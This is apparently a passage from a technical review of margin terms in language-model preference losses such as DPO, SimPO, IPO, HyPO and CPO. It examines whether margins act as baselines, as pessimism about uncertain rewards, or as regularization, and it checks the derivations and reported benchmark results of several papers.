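The positive constant again leads to caution, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments, but the cautious behaviour varies. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) finds that when an agent learns from its own fresh samples, a lower baseline makes it commit to the actions it has already tried. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), which trains on older samples, a negative baseline instead discourages the policy from moving far from the one that generated the data, while a positive baseline makes the trained policy more deterministic.

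### Applying the analogy to preference pairs

The most direct equivalent in preference learning is to add a constant c to the reward of every response. The loss depends only on the difference in reward between the two responses being compared, so c cancels and the data can't determine it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes that Bradley-Terry scores are unique only up to an additive constant, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Methods that use the overall level of reward have to fix it some other way, as *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* does with a condition on the average reward.

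A margin does not cancel this way because the label determines which response has to overcome it. If A beats B in seven of ten comparisons, a right shift reduces A's lead in those seven and B's lead in the other three, which no constant added to all responses could do. Sun and colleagues' constant also leaves the differences between true values unchanged, whereas a margin changes the best-fitting gap whenever the judges favor one response without being unanimous.

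The connection with initialization partly holds. If every pair has a single label, the loss is −log σ(e), where e = d − m. This is plain DPO's loss, but e starts at −m instead of zero. A right shift of 1 is therefore like running plain DPO from a policy that has every winner 1 behind its loser, and then adding 1 to the final gaps. This is exact if each gap can move freely and approximate in a network where pairs share parameters. The analogy fails when judges disagree, because no starting gap can be too low for both responses.

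Even where it holds, a low starting point doesn't make the policy cautious as it did in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Their agent avoided untried actions because it had no data to correct the low estimates. A margin applies only to pairs in the dataset, which are the pairs that training corrects. A response that no judge has compared with another has no label and so no margin.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A beat B in a comparison, and nobody has judged C. The reference gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. One policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 8% and 32%, and another gives them 8.8%, 1.2% and 90%. Both policies have a gap of 2 between A and B, so their losses are equal whether the margin shifts the loss right, left or not at all. A cautious method should prefer the first policy and an exploratory one might prefer the second, but changing the margin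 can't produce either preference.

Cao and colleagues' imitation term can distinguish between the two policies. Raising the log-probabilities of both A and B favours the first policy, and lowering them favours the second. This is the closest equivalent in preference training to Sun and colleagues' constant. Equal changes to the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser cancel in d, so developers would have to add this term to the loss separately, whatever margin they chose.

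## The case that margins are pessimism about uncertain rewards

A penalty on uncertain rewards changes a preference loss only if it differs between the two responses, because a constant added to every reward cancels out. Xiong and colleagues show that penalizing uncertain rewards gives the DPO loss with a separate margin for each pair, so some margins are exactly pessimism about uncertain rewards. This holds only under strict conditions, which most margins in use don't meet.

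### From an uncertainty penalty to a margin

Let Γ(x, y) measure how uncertain the reward of a response is, and let k set how heavily developers penalize that uncertainty. The earlier derivation for a cost attached to each response applies, with kΓ as the cost. The pessimistic policy encodes r − kΓ, so the reward gap that explains the judges' choices is d + kΓ(x, y_w) − kΓ(x, y_l), and the margin is

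m = k[Γ(x, y_l) − Γ(x, y_w)].

The loss printed in Proposition 1 of Xiong and colleagues' paper is missing its leading minus sign and the coefficient k. The algorithm that the loss implements does include this coefficient, which the paper calls β (it uses η for the KL strength). Omitting k matters because the paper's guarantee requires k to grow with the number of features in the reward model.

That guarantee applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response. With high probability, the pessimistic policy then falls short of any other policy by at most 2k times the average uncertainty of that other policy's responses. The data therefore have to cover the responses of a good policy, but not everything a model could generate.

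Xiong and colleagues also analyse a version that penalizes the uncertainty of the policy's average features instead of averaging the uncertainty over responses. Errors in opposite directions can then cancel, so the guarantee is tighter. This version doesn't assign a separate penalty to each response, so it doesn't reduce to a margin. The version that does has a looser guarantee, but existing training methods can implement it.

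### When pessimism shifts the loss to the right

Suppose the penalty kΓ is 0.2 for the winner and 0.7 for the loser. The margin is 0.5, a right shift. If the winner has the penalty of 0.7 and the loser 0.2, the margin is −0.5, a left shift. If the penalties are equal, the margin is zero, whether both are 0.2 or both are 5. (An optimistic bonus would reverse the signs.)

The difference from a constant margin is easiest to see when judges disagree. In the earlier example, 70% of judges prefer A to B on the prompt, β = 1, and the reference gives each response a probability of one half. The table shows the best-fitting gap between A and B when one response has a penalty of 0.2 and the other 0.7.

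| Margin | Gap if B is more uncertain | Gap if A is more uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Pessimistic, +0.5 or −0.5 | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| Constant, +0.5 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

If B is more uncertain, the pessimistic margin is +0.5 on every vote for A and −0.5 on every vote for B, and the fitted gap moves by exactly 0.5 in A's favour. If A is more uncertain, the gap moves by the same amount in B's favour. The constant margin widens A's lead even when A is the more uncertain response.

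A constant margin is an uncertainty penalty only if every loser is more uncertain than its winner by the same amount. This is impossible when a dataset ranks three responses to one prompt. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, a margin of 0.5 on the first two pairs makes C's penalty 1 larger than A's, but the third pair requires a difference of 0.5. Only a margin of zero satisfies all three. A dataset with one pair per prompt, like those Meng and colleagues built for SimPO from the best and worst of five responses, avoids the contradiction, but the difference in uncertainty must still be the same for every prompt.

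### Whether losers are more uncertain

A weaker claim is that losing responses are more uncertain on average, so a constant right shift roughly approximates pessimism. In Xiong and colleagues' linear model, a response's uncertainty Γ is the distance between its features and a fixed reference point, with more weight on directions in which the data contain few comparisons. The reference point is usually the average features of the reference policy's own responses, so a typical response from that policy has low uncertainty by definition.

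This favours a right shift when winners resemble the reference policy's outputs and losers don't. That situation is plausible because developers often create the reference policy by fine-tuning a model on the winners. Bad responses may also vary more than good ones, which would put them further from the average.

When a much stronger model wrote the winning responses in a dataset, those are plausibly the unfamiliar ones, so pessimism calls for a left shift instead. When the pair is the best and worst of five samples from the same model, there is no obvious reason for either response to be less familiar than the other. Xiong and colleagues cite a bound under which choosing the best of five moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most 0.81, and reversing the ranking gives the same bound for the worst.

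The definition of Γ also limits the size of the margin. Two distances to the same point can't differ by more than the distance between the two responses, so the margin on a pair is at most k times the uncertainty about that comparison. If the dataset contains n copies of the comparison, the limit is k/√n, so a hundred copies cap the margin at 0.1k. A constant γ doesn't shrink as data is added. If γ works because it approximates pessimism, its best value should fall as developers add more pairs of the same kind, which would be simple to test.

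### Responses that no judge has seen

An uncertainty penalty is mainly meant to keep the policy away from responses with little data, and the margin does this only indirectly. Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with estimated rewards of 0.42, −0.42 and 0. Judges have compared A with B many times but have never seen C, so the penalties are 0.2 each for A and B and 2 for C. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, and β = 1.

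| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a penalty | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| With the penalty | 65% | 28% | 7% |

The penalty takes most of the probability away from C. But the dataset's only pair is A and B, which have equal penalties, so the margin is zero and the loss is the same as plain DPO's. A language model could minimize this loss while giving C a probability of 7%, 31% or 90%.

Xiong and colleagues' equivalence proof avoids this problem because their reward model is linear. Fitting it to the pairs also determines the reward of C, and subtracting the penalty everywhere lowers C's probability. A language model trained on the margin loss has to learn from the pairs to give unfamiliar responses less probability, and the loss doesn't guarantee that it will generalize this way. Reinforcement learning with the reward r − kΓ is more direct because it penalizes the policy whenever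 it writes an uncertain response.

The result also requires a finite best-fitting reward, which Xiong and colleagues ensure by capping the size of the reward weights. Without such a cap, an uncertainty margin on consistently labelled pairs changes only the path of training, like any other finite margin.

### Penalizing uncertainty with an ensemble

Applying the formula requires an uncertainty estimate for each response. Xiong and colleagues call estimating this uncertainty an open problem for neural networks, and suggest training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. Their experiments focus on collecting new labels and labelling samples with a reward model, so Houliston and colleagues provide the most direct test of the margin.

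Houliston and colleagues add a term Δ to d in the loss, so m = −Δ. They want the policy to learn less from uncertain pairs, which they describe as "the opposite effect" to that of an older loss, softmax-margin. Softmax-margin subtracts a non-negative cost from the gap, a right shift that makes the policy learn more from high-cost pairs.

The paper's first scheme sets Δ = u(x, y_w) − u(x, y_l), where u is the uncertainty. This has the correct sign for pessimism, but it doesn't always reduce the update on uncertain pairs. When the loser is more uncertain than the winner, Δ is negative, the loss shifts to the right and the pair gets a larger update. The paper also describes this as pessimistic, which is reasonable because the update lowers the probability of an uncertain response.

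A second scheme adds the two uncertainties, Δ = u(x, y_w) + u(x, y_l). This is always a left shift, so it does reverse the softmax-margin loss, but it no longer corresponds to the reward r − u. In the 70–30 example, uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.7 give a fitted gap of 0.60 whichever response is more uncertain. The policy moves towards the reference's odds and doesn't favour the less uncertain response. The derivation also treats the uncertainty of a difference as the sum of two standard deviations. For independent errors with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, not 0.7.

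The third scheme, which the paper recommends, multiplies the reward by e^(−u/τ), where τ controls the strength of the penalty. This multiplies each implicit reward in the loss by e^(u/τ). Equal uncertainties no longer cancel, but the penalty depends on where zero lies. A factor of 1/1.3 lowers a reward of 1 to 0.77 but raises a reward of −1 to −0.77, so uncertainty makes a bad response look better. Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero, so the penalty's direction is partly arbitrary.

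Houliston and colleagues tested the schemes on GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), using the 160,800 training pairs of the Anthropic dialogue data. To estimate uncertainty, they trained five reward models on different 90% samples of the data. The same ensemble scored the trained models' responses to 500 test prompts. Plain DPO had a mean score of −0.001. The table gives the scores for three strengths of penalty, each with a standard error of about 0.011.

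| Scheme | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of uncertainties | −0.005 | 0.021 | −0.015 |
| Sum of uncertainties | 0.032 | 0.042 | 0.028 |
| Multiplication | 0.056 | 0.099 | 0.097 |

The difference of uncertainties, the only scheme that matches Xiong and colleagues' result, is hard to distinguish from plain DPO. This may be because the winner's and loser's uncertainties are equal. On the test set, the reported mean is 0.0391269987 for both. The reward models' outputs went through a softmax over each pair, which makes the two probabilities add up to one, so the spread across five models is the same for the winner's probability as for the loser's. If training used these uncertainties, the margin was zero on every pair apart from rounding error, and the experiment didn't test pessimism.

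If the uncertainties were equal, the multiplication scheme would multiply the whole gap by a common factor, about 1.3 at the 30% setting, which is equivalent to raising β from 0.6 to 0.78 on an average pair. Houliston and colleagues tuned the baseline over β values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, so a slightly larger β might account for some of the gain. Running the baseline at 0.78 would show how much of the gain uncertainty could still explain.

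On the 50 prompts whose dataset responses had the highest total uncertainty, plain DPO scored −0.271. The multiplication scheme scored between −0.222 and −0.069, better than DPO at every strength. The sum scored between −0.559 and −0.289, worse than DPO at every strength, although it was designed for uncertain pairs. The difference scheme was slightly worse than DPO at 10% and 30% but much better at 50%, scoring −0.086.

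I wouldn't put much weight on these scores, because the ensemble predicts the human choice only about 67% of the time. For example, when asked which herbs cure cancer, one of the models trained with the difference margin produced a garbled list of supposed remedies. The ensemble gave that list a score of 3.1 and gave 0.65 to the dataset's preferred answer, which warns the user not to treat cancer with herbs.

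### A utility anchor for each prompt

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, replace the direct comparison with two comparisons against a score a(x), which a small trainable layer computes from the prompt. Writing s_w and s_l for the implicit rewards of the winner and loser, the loss is

−log σ(s_w − a) − log σ(a − s_l).

The preferred response should score above the anchor and the rejected response below it. Wang and colleagues call the anchor an uncertainty penalty and argue that their objective is a lower bound on the ordinary preference likelihood, an approach similar to pessimistic reinforcement learning.

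The inequality is correct. For any numbers p and q,

σ(p)σ(q) = 1/(1 + e^(−p) + e^(−q) + e^(−p−q)) ≤ 1/(1 + e^(−p−q)) = σ(p + q),

and setting p = s_w − a and q = a − s_l gives the bound. But it holds for any anchor, including a random number, so it provides no evidence that the anchor measures uncertainty. It is also a bound on the probability of a label, whereas pessimism needs a lower bound on the reward of a response.

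The derivation in the paper's appendix subtracts a penalty û(x) from the reward. Because the penalty depends only on the prompt, it appears in the DPO loss as −û(x) + û(x) and cancels. A penalty that is the same for all responses to a prompt can't make the policy prefer the better-known ones. The new loss comes from splitting the comparison in two after this cancellation, and the split has its own effect.

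If the anchor can take any value for each prompt, the best value lies halfway between the two scores, and the loss becomes

−2 log σ(d/2).

At d = 2, the gradient weight is 0.27, the same as with a right shift of 1, compared with 0.12 for DPO. When 70% of judges prefer A, the best-fitting gap is 1.69, twice that of plain DPO. An ideal anchor therefore produces a less conservative policy than DPO at the same β. Trained anchors may not be ideal. Wang and colleagues find that the anchor lies between the two scores when they train Gemma-2-9B, but on Mistral-7B they report a lower KL divergence than with DPO, especially early in training.

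They evaluated the method on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge model compares each response with one from a fixed model. These are the win rates after adjustment for response length:

| Starting model | DPO | DPO with anchor | SimPO | SimPO with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20.5% | 23.1% | 29.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 41.2% | 50.1% | 51.2% |
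| Gemma-2-9B | 68.8% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 73.5% |

The gains are small and don't appear on every model. When Wang and colleagues repeated the evaluation of the Mistral models three times, SimPO averaged 28.87% both with and without the anchor. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical questions, adding the anchor to DPO lowered the win rate from 13.4% to 11.1% on Mistral and from 33.9% to 32.1% on Llama, but adding it to SimPO raised the rate from 27.7% to 34.4% on Llama.

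They also swapped the winner and loser in 40% of the training pairs. On Mistral, SimPO's length-adjusted win rate fell by 9.0% of its original value without the anchor and by 2.1% with it. On Llama, it fell by 6.4% without the anchor and 4.9% with it, but the unadjusted win rate fell much further with the anchor (12.2%) than without it (2.9%). The halved gap in the loss may explain some of the robustness. A pair that the policy ranks wrongly by 2 has a weight of 0.73, compared with 0.88 in DPO, so a mislabelled pair would do less damage even without any estimate of which rewards are uncertain.

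The method also adds a constant γ to the anchor. This γ plays a different role from SimPO's, because raising the anchor makes the winner's comparison harder and the loser's easier. The trainable part of the anchor can offset much of this change. On Gemma, constants between 5 and 20 gave win rates between 67.7% and 73.5%, whereas SimPO worked with γ = 5 and produced incoherent text at 10, 16 and 20.

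### Limiting the gap with conformal prediction

In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from conformal prediction, which turns a model's predictions into sets of outcomes that contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. They train a pilot policy with DPO on part of the labelled data and use another part to measure how often its predictions are wrong. For each new unlabelled pair, this gives a set containing "A wins", "B wins", both or neither.

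The final policy trains on these sets. If the set contains only "A wins", the loss on the pair is

−log σ(d) + ε · max(d, 0),

where d is A's implicit reward minus B's, and ε is the largest probability that the method still allows for B winning. If the set contains both outcomes or neither, the loss is −log σ(−|d|), which is smallest when d is zero.

Liu and colleagues derive this loss by assuming the worst preference probabilities compatible with each set. For positive gaps, it equals the average DPO loss when A wins a fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons and B wins the rest, so the best-fitting gap is log[(1 − ε)/ε]. In their main experiment on pairwise data, ε is 0.13, the best-fitting gap is 1.87, and the policy's implied probability that A wins is 87%.

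For moderate gaps, the penalty has the same effect as a left shift, although it isn't a margin because it sits outside the sigmoid. At d = 1, it lowers the gradient weight from 0.27 to 0.14, as a margin of −0.85 would. When d exceeds 1.87, the penalty pulls the gap back down. No margin can do this on a pair with a single label, because the weight σ(m − d) is always positive.

"Pessimism" here refers to the probability of a preference, not the reward of a response. In the earlier example of two equally rated responses, subtracting each reward's uncertainty favoured the response that judges had compared more often. In LatentCP-DPO, a pilot policy that rates the two equally gives both outcomes the same probability, so the set contains both or neither. The target gap is then zero, and the trained policy keeps the reference's odds, even if the reference favours the response that judges have rarely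 compared.

The penalty may also remain when it is no longer useful. Liu and colleagues prove that, with the calibration sample and error rates held fixed, the bias from the sets can persist however many unlabelled pairs the final stage uses. In a simulation with known rewards, the remaining bias was tiny, as the shortfall from the best policy fell from 0.00057 with 128 pairs to 0.000027 with about a million and then levelled off.

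After 32 updates of training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human preferences, LatentCP-DPO ranked 59.7% of 1,200 test pairs correctly and DPO 58.4%, averaged over three runs. With a test set of this size, a single accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the difference could be chance. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B and rankings of six responses, the accuracies were 66.6% for LatentCP-DPO and 66.5% for DPO.

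LatentCP-DPO showed its clearest benefit when Liu and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels and trained for longer. Between the fourth and eighth passes through the data, DPO's test accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1%. Its test loss rose from 0.68 to 0.73, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving every outcome a probability of one half. LatentCP-DPO's accuracy stayed near 57.4% and its test loss stayed at 0.68.

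Two other differences could explain this result. LatentCP-DPO used ε = 0.2, which matched the fraction of flipped labels, so the loss's target confidence was roughly right from the start. Its final stage also trained on the pilot policy's predictions, while DPO trained on the noisy labels and could memorize them. If DPO had stopped after the fourth pass, it would have trailed LatentCP-DPO by only about 0.3 percentage points. A fairer test would give DPO the same 20% allowance for wrong labels, or train it on the pilot's predictions too.

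Liu and colleagues also varied the permitted error rate of the prediction sets on HelpSteer2, which moved ε from 0.03 to 0.47. Accuracy stayed between 59.4% and 60.6% and was highest at 0.47, where the best gap is only 0.13. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap, so even a very strong limit on the gap's size needn't hurt accuracy. Testing whether the limit improves the policy requires judging the responses the policy writes. Liu and colleagues did this for Qwen3-8B on 128 prompts, using a separate reward model as the judge, and the mean scores were 0.1247 for LatentCP-DPO and 0.1238 for DPO.

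## The case that margins act as regularization

A margin could regularize training by limiting how far each pair moves, or by removing the gradient from pairs that have moved far enough. A margin in the logistic loss does neither completely, because the gradient weight shrinks as the winner's lead grows but never reaches zero. Some other losses have a similar target, and their gradient does reach zero there, so they better support the regularization view.

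### Losses that stop at the target

IPO, which Azar, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, uses a squared error. Let g be DPO's implicit reward gap without the factor β, so that d = βg. The IPO loss is

(g − 1/(2τ))²,

where a larger τ means stronger regularization. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats (units of natural logarithm), so training tries to multiply the reference's odds of the winner over the loser by e^5, or about 150. If a pair overshoots, the loss pulls it back.

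SLiC-HF's hinge loss stops widening the gap between the winner's and loser's log-probabilities once it reaches the target δ, but it doesn't shrink a larger gap. It measures this gap on the policy alone, without a reference model. If the gap already exceeds δ in the starting model, the hinge loss has no gradient on that pair, whereas IPO still trains the policy to widen the gap by 1/(2τ).

The table shows how hard each loss pushes the gap upward when the target is 1.

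| Current gap | Squared error | Hinge | Logistic loss, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 4 | −6 | 0 | 0.05 |

IPO and the hinge loss treat disagreement among judges differently. If a fraction p of judges prefer A, IPO's best-fitting gap is (2p − 1)/(2τ), so a 55% majority produces 10% of the gap for a unanimous pair, and a 70% majority produces 40%. The hinge's best-fitting gap is δ for any majority, however slim. The hinge therefore limits overconfidence on unanimous pairs but doesn't adjust the gap for how contested the other pairs are.

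With both losses, a higher target lets the policy move further, so a larger right shift means weaker regularization. The shape of the loss creates the limit, and the margin only sets where it lies. The limit does not constrain responses that are missing from the comparison data, and updates on other pairs can push a pair's gap above its target.

Stopping doesn't reliably improve results. In Sun and colleagues' experiments for *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, IPO's length-controlled (LC) win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was well below DPO's on Llama-3-8B (38.3% against 46.8%), Gemma-2-9B (61.3% against 67.8%) and Qwen2.5-7B (25.1% against 32.3%), but slightly above it on Mistral-7B (24.0% against 22.5%). *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports IPO behind DPO on Llama and Gemma and ahead on Mistral.

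### A fixed cutoff, and β as a filter

A different stopping rule did much better. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, keep SimPO's length-normalized score but replace the logistic loss with a ReLU, a function that returns positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If M is the winner's average log-probability per token minus the loser's, the loss is

max(0, γ − M).

This is SLiC-HF's hinge with length normalization and without the term that keeps the model near its starting point. Pairs below the cutoff γ have a gradient weight of 1 and pairs above it have a weight of 0, so β is no longer needed.

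As β grows, SimPO's gradient approaches RePO's cutoff, apart from an overall factor of β that optimizers such as Adam largely normalize away. If SimPO's margin is written as βγ, so that γ is also in log-probability per token, its gradient weight is σ(β(γ − M)). With γ = 0.3 and β = 2, the weight falls only from 0.65 to 0.35 as M goes from 0 to 0.6. With β = 10, it falls from 0.95 to 0.05.

Wu, Huang and colleagues tested SimPO with β at 1, 3, 5 and 10 while holding γ fixed. Its AlpacaEval 2 results improved with each increase before levelling off. RePO's win rates were 51.1% on Llama-3-8B and 66.6% on Gemma-2-9B, about the same as SimPO's with a large β. They also report that RePO matched SimPO on Llama, Mistral and Gemma with a single cutoff of γ = 0.5.

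The paper's strongest evidence for regularization comes from varying the cutoff, γ. As γ increased, the average gap across the training pairs kept growing, but the LC win rate rose and then fell, so widening the gap eventually stopped improving the responses. The paper attributes the poor results at low γ to "under-filtering", but a low cutoff removes more pairs, so the problem is more likely too little training.

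The share of pairs with no gradient rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400. A pair above the cutoff at step 400 may have contributed to earlier updates, so the paper goes too far when it summarizes this as less data giving better alignment. Showing that those pairs were unnecessary would require leaving them out from the start. The results do suggest that a policy loses little when training stops widening gaps that are already wide. The RePO++ variant keeps this cutoff but uses SimPO's logistic weights below it, so the worst-ranked pairs get the most weight.

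*ξ-DPO*, from May 2026, likewise describes SimPO's β as an implicit filter on training samples. The paper also found that the effect of γ depends on the dataset, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose γ = 0.3 and β = 10, and the starting gaps in one dataset lie between −0.1 and 0.1 per token. Every pair then starts well below the target, and the weights run from 0.98 down to 0.88, so the pairs count almost equally. If the gaps in another dataset are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the weights run from nearly 1 down to 0.001, and about a third of the pairs start above the cutoff, so the loss filters this dataset from the first step.

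### The margin already inside DPO

*AMaPO* points out that DPO has a margin if the score excludes the reference term. Let Δ be the policy's log-probability for the winner minus its log-probability for the loser, and Δ_ref the same gap for the reference. The margin is then βΔ_ref, which is positive when the reference favours the winner and negative when it favours the loser. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for large β, the loss divided by β approaches the hinge max(0, Δ_ref − Δ). Because the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every pair starts at the hinge's target, Δ = Δ_ref.

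Suppose the reference favours the loser by 20 nats, and training has reduced the policy's preference for the loser to 10 nats. With β = 0.1, d = 0.1 × (−10 + 20) = 1. The gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, although the policy is still about 22,000 times as likely to write the loser as the winner. Once the two responses are equally likely, the weight is 0.12. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction".

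Pairs like this are common. Yuan and colleagues measured Δ_ref on UltraFeedback with three versions of Llama-3-8B as the reference. Even the best of them, which had already been trained with SimPO, gave the loser a higher log-probability on about 45% of pairs. However, length makes these gaps an imperfect measure of quality. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so it is usually lower for longer responses, and the loser may score higher mainly because it is shorter.

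Whether DPO is making a mistake on these pairs depends on what the KL penalty is for. The policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty satisfies

Δ = Δ_ref + (reward gap)/β.

If the true reward gap in the example is 1, this gives −20 + 10 = −10. A policy that still favours the loser by 10 nats is therefore optimal under the KL-regularized objective. The weight of 0.27 is also the probability that a Bradley-Terry judge would pick the loser, so with enough judges, the effects of votes for the two responses would cancel at this point. The negative margin results from the KL penalty, so objecting to it means objecting to regularizing that strongly towards that reference.

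Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also prefer the loser here, but they argue that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives on such pairs. They state a theorem that the two are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy favours the winner of every pair. Their proof doesn't support this, because they change their assumption about the labels halfway through. For pairs that meet the condition, they assume that judges choose each response with its Bradley-Terry probability, which gives DPO a finite best gap, but for pairs that violate it, they assume that the same response always wins, which makes the best gap infinite. Labels that always pick the same winner make the gap infinite whichever response the reference favours, and Bradley-Terry labels give the RLHF solution in both cases.

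They also estimate that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. The average reward gap divided by β is 0.20 in this estimate, so the average gap is only 0.02, and a Bradley-Terry judge would choose the winner just 50.5% of the time. The reward scores are probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale, in which case the estimate mostly measures how often the reference favours the loser.

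### Correcting the reference gap

Yuan and colleagues propose HyPO, a one-line change to DPO that replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref). This changes the loss only when the reference favours the loser. The reference term then becomes zero, which amounts to adding a right shift of β|Δ_ref| to DPO. In the example above, the shift is 2 and the gradient weight rises from 0.27 to 0.73.

In a comparison with identical settings on Llama-3-8B, the share of evaluation pairs on which the policy gave the winner a higher probability rose from 55.9% with DPO to 60.4% with HyPO. HyPO's responses also beat DPO's 55.9% of the time on AlpacaEval 2. The main experiments change two more things. They use a model already trained with SimPO as the reference, and they add a constant margin of 10 nats, which is 0.1 or 1 in reward units depending on β. These are the LC win rates:

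| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 22.6% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 35.1% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 24.3% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 40.9% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

On the instruction-tuned Mistral, HyPO leads SimPO by 7.9 points (47.9% against 40.0%) before adjusting for length but by only 0.5 points after, which suggests that longer responses account for much of the unadjusted gain.

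The paper's ablation on the Llama models separates the effects of the three changes. Averaged over adjusted and unadjusted win rates, DPO scored 32.1%, clipping the reference gap alone raised the score to about 36.8%, and the full method reached 41.0%. The constant margin added 1.5 points when the reference was the SimPO-trained model and 0.1 points when it was the ordinary one. Most of the benefit therefore came from changing what the policy was compared with, and very little came from the constant margin.

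Yang and colleagues instead change the RLHF objective. They add a reward for widening the log-probability gap on the pairs in the dataset, which leads to the DPO loss with the margin

m = γ[1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)].

The method is called constrained preference optimization (CPO). Its margin is always positive and is largest for responses that are unlikely under the reference model. As printed, the formula can't work with whole-response probabilities. If a response has a log-probability of −200 under the reference model, then 1/π_ref is about 10^87, and no reasonable γ would make that a usable margin. The experiments use γ = 0.25, so they presumably rescale the probabilities. If they use an average probability per token, and that average is around 0.5 for both responses, the margin is about 1 and differs little from a constant.

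On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6%, compared with 25.9% for SimPO, 25.1% for DPO, 20.4% for IPO and 15.1% for SLiC-HF. Its lead was larger on Arena-Hard, where it scored 32.6%, compared with 30.0% for SimPO and 28.9% for DPO, with 90% confidence intervals of roughly plus or minus two points.

In a more informative experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from part of the dataset. They then trained the damaged model on the rest of the dataset, once with DPO and once with CPO. The last two columns give LC win rates.

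| Data used to damage the reference | Pairs on which it favours the loser | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.1% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The right shift helps a great deal when the reference is bad, as we would expect if it mainly weakens the pull towards the reference. A smaller β would also weaken that pull. In the earlier example, β = 0.01 would leave the gradient weight at 0.48 instead of 0.27. The experiment has no run with a smaller β, so it doesn't show that the margin does anything a smaller β wouldn't. The comparison by Yuan and colleagues is somewhat better in this respect, since they chose DPO's β from 0.01 and 0.1.

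The two papers seem to disagree about clipping. Yang and colleagues tested HyPO's clipping rule as a baseline, and its LC win rate was 23.9%, far below CPO's 34.0%. They used a newer judge model for this test, which by itself raised CPO's score from 26.6% to 34.0%, and they don't report DPO's score with that judge. CPO therefore beat clipping, but the test doesn't show whether clipping beat DPO. The paper also proposes E-CPOC, which has stronger theoretical guarantees but no experiments. E-CPOC replaces Δ_ref with a smooth version of max(Δ_ref, γ), so the low-scoring clipping baseline is nearly the same method with γ set to zero.

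Both corrections make training less conservative by removing a restraint only on pairs where the reference and the label disagree. This is a good idea if the label is right, but Yuan and colleagues note that HyPO may amplify the error when the label is wrong and the reference is right.

### Margins for doubtful labels

γ-PO, the method of Sun and colleagues, tries to protect the policy from wrong labels by lowering the margin on pairs with narrow gaps. The margin rises along an S-shaped curve with the gap, and a penalty keeps the margins from spreading too far apart.

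Suppose one pair has a gap of 0 and another a gap of 3. With a constant margin of 1, their gradient weights are 0.73 and 0.12, so the first pair counts about six times as much as the second. With margins of 0.5 and 1.5 instead, the weights are 0.62 and 0.18, and the ratio falls to about three and a half. γ-PO therefore shifts weight towards wide-gap pairs, which RePO drops altogether. Both papers report results at least as good as SimPO's, so the benchmarks don't show which pairs should count.

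A narrow gap is also an unreliable sign of a bad label. It may mean that the two responses are equally good, or that the policy hasn't learned the pair yet. Reducing the weight of such pairs favours the rankings the policy already gives.

Sun and colleagues connect their method to label smoothing, which treats each label as wrong with some probability ε. Their theorem equates the values of the two losses, but on a correctly ranked pair this makes a lower margin correspond to a negative ε, the opposite of what they intend. Equating the gradients gives the intended direction, since a lower margin and a positive ε both weaken the push to widen the gap. The two methods differ when the gap is already wide. With ε = 0.1 and no margin, the label-smoothing loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, so training narrows any wider gap, whereas a lower margin only slows the widening.

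γ-PO's margins reweight preference pairs rather than regularize the policy. The gradient on a pair is SimPO's multiplied by σ(γ_i − d)/σ(γ − d), where γ_i is the pair's own margin and γ is the constant one. This factor is always positive, so a developer could get identical updates by keeping the constant margin and weighting each pair by this factor. Positive weights can change how much a label counts, but they can't limit how confident the policy should become about it.

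Sun and colleagues tested robustness by swapping the winner and loser in some of Mistral-7B's training pairs. The table shows the average of the two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and the Arena-Hard win rate.

| Labels swapped | SimPO | SimPO with label smoothing | SimPO with γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 27.1% | 29.0% |
| 10% | 24.9% | 25.9% | 26.3% |
| 20% | 23.1% | 24.1% | 24.7% |

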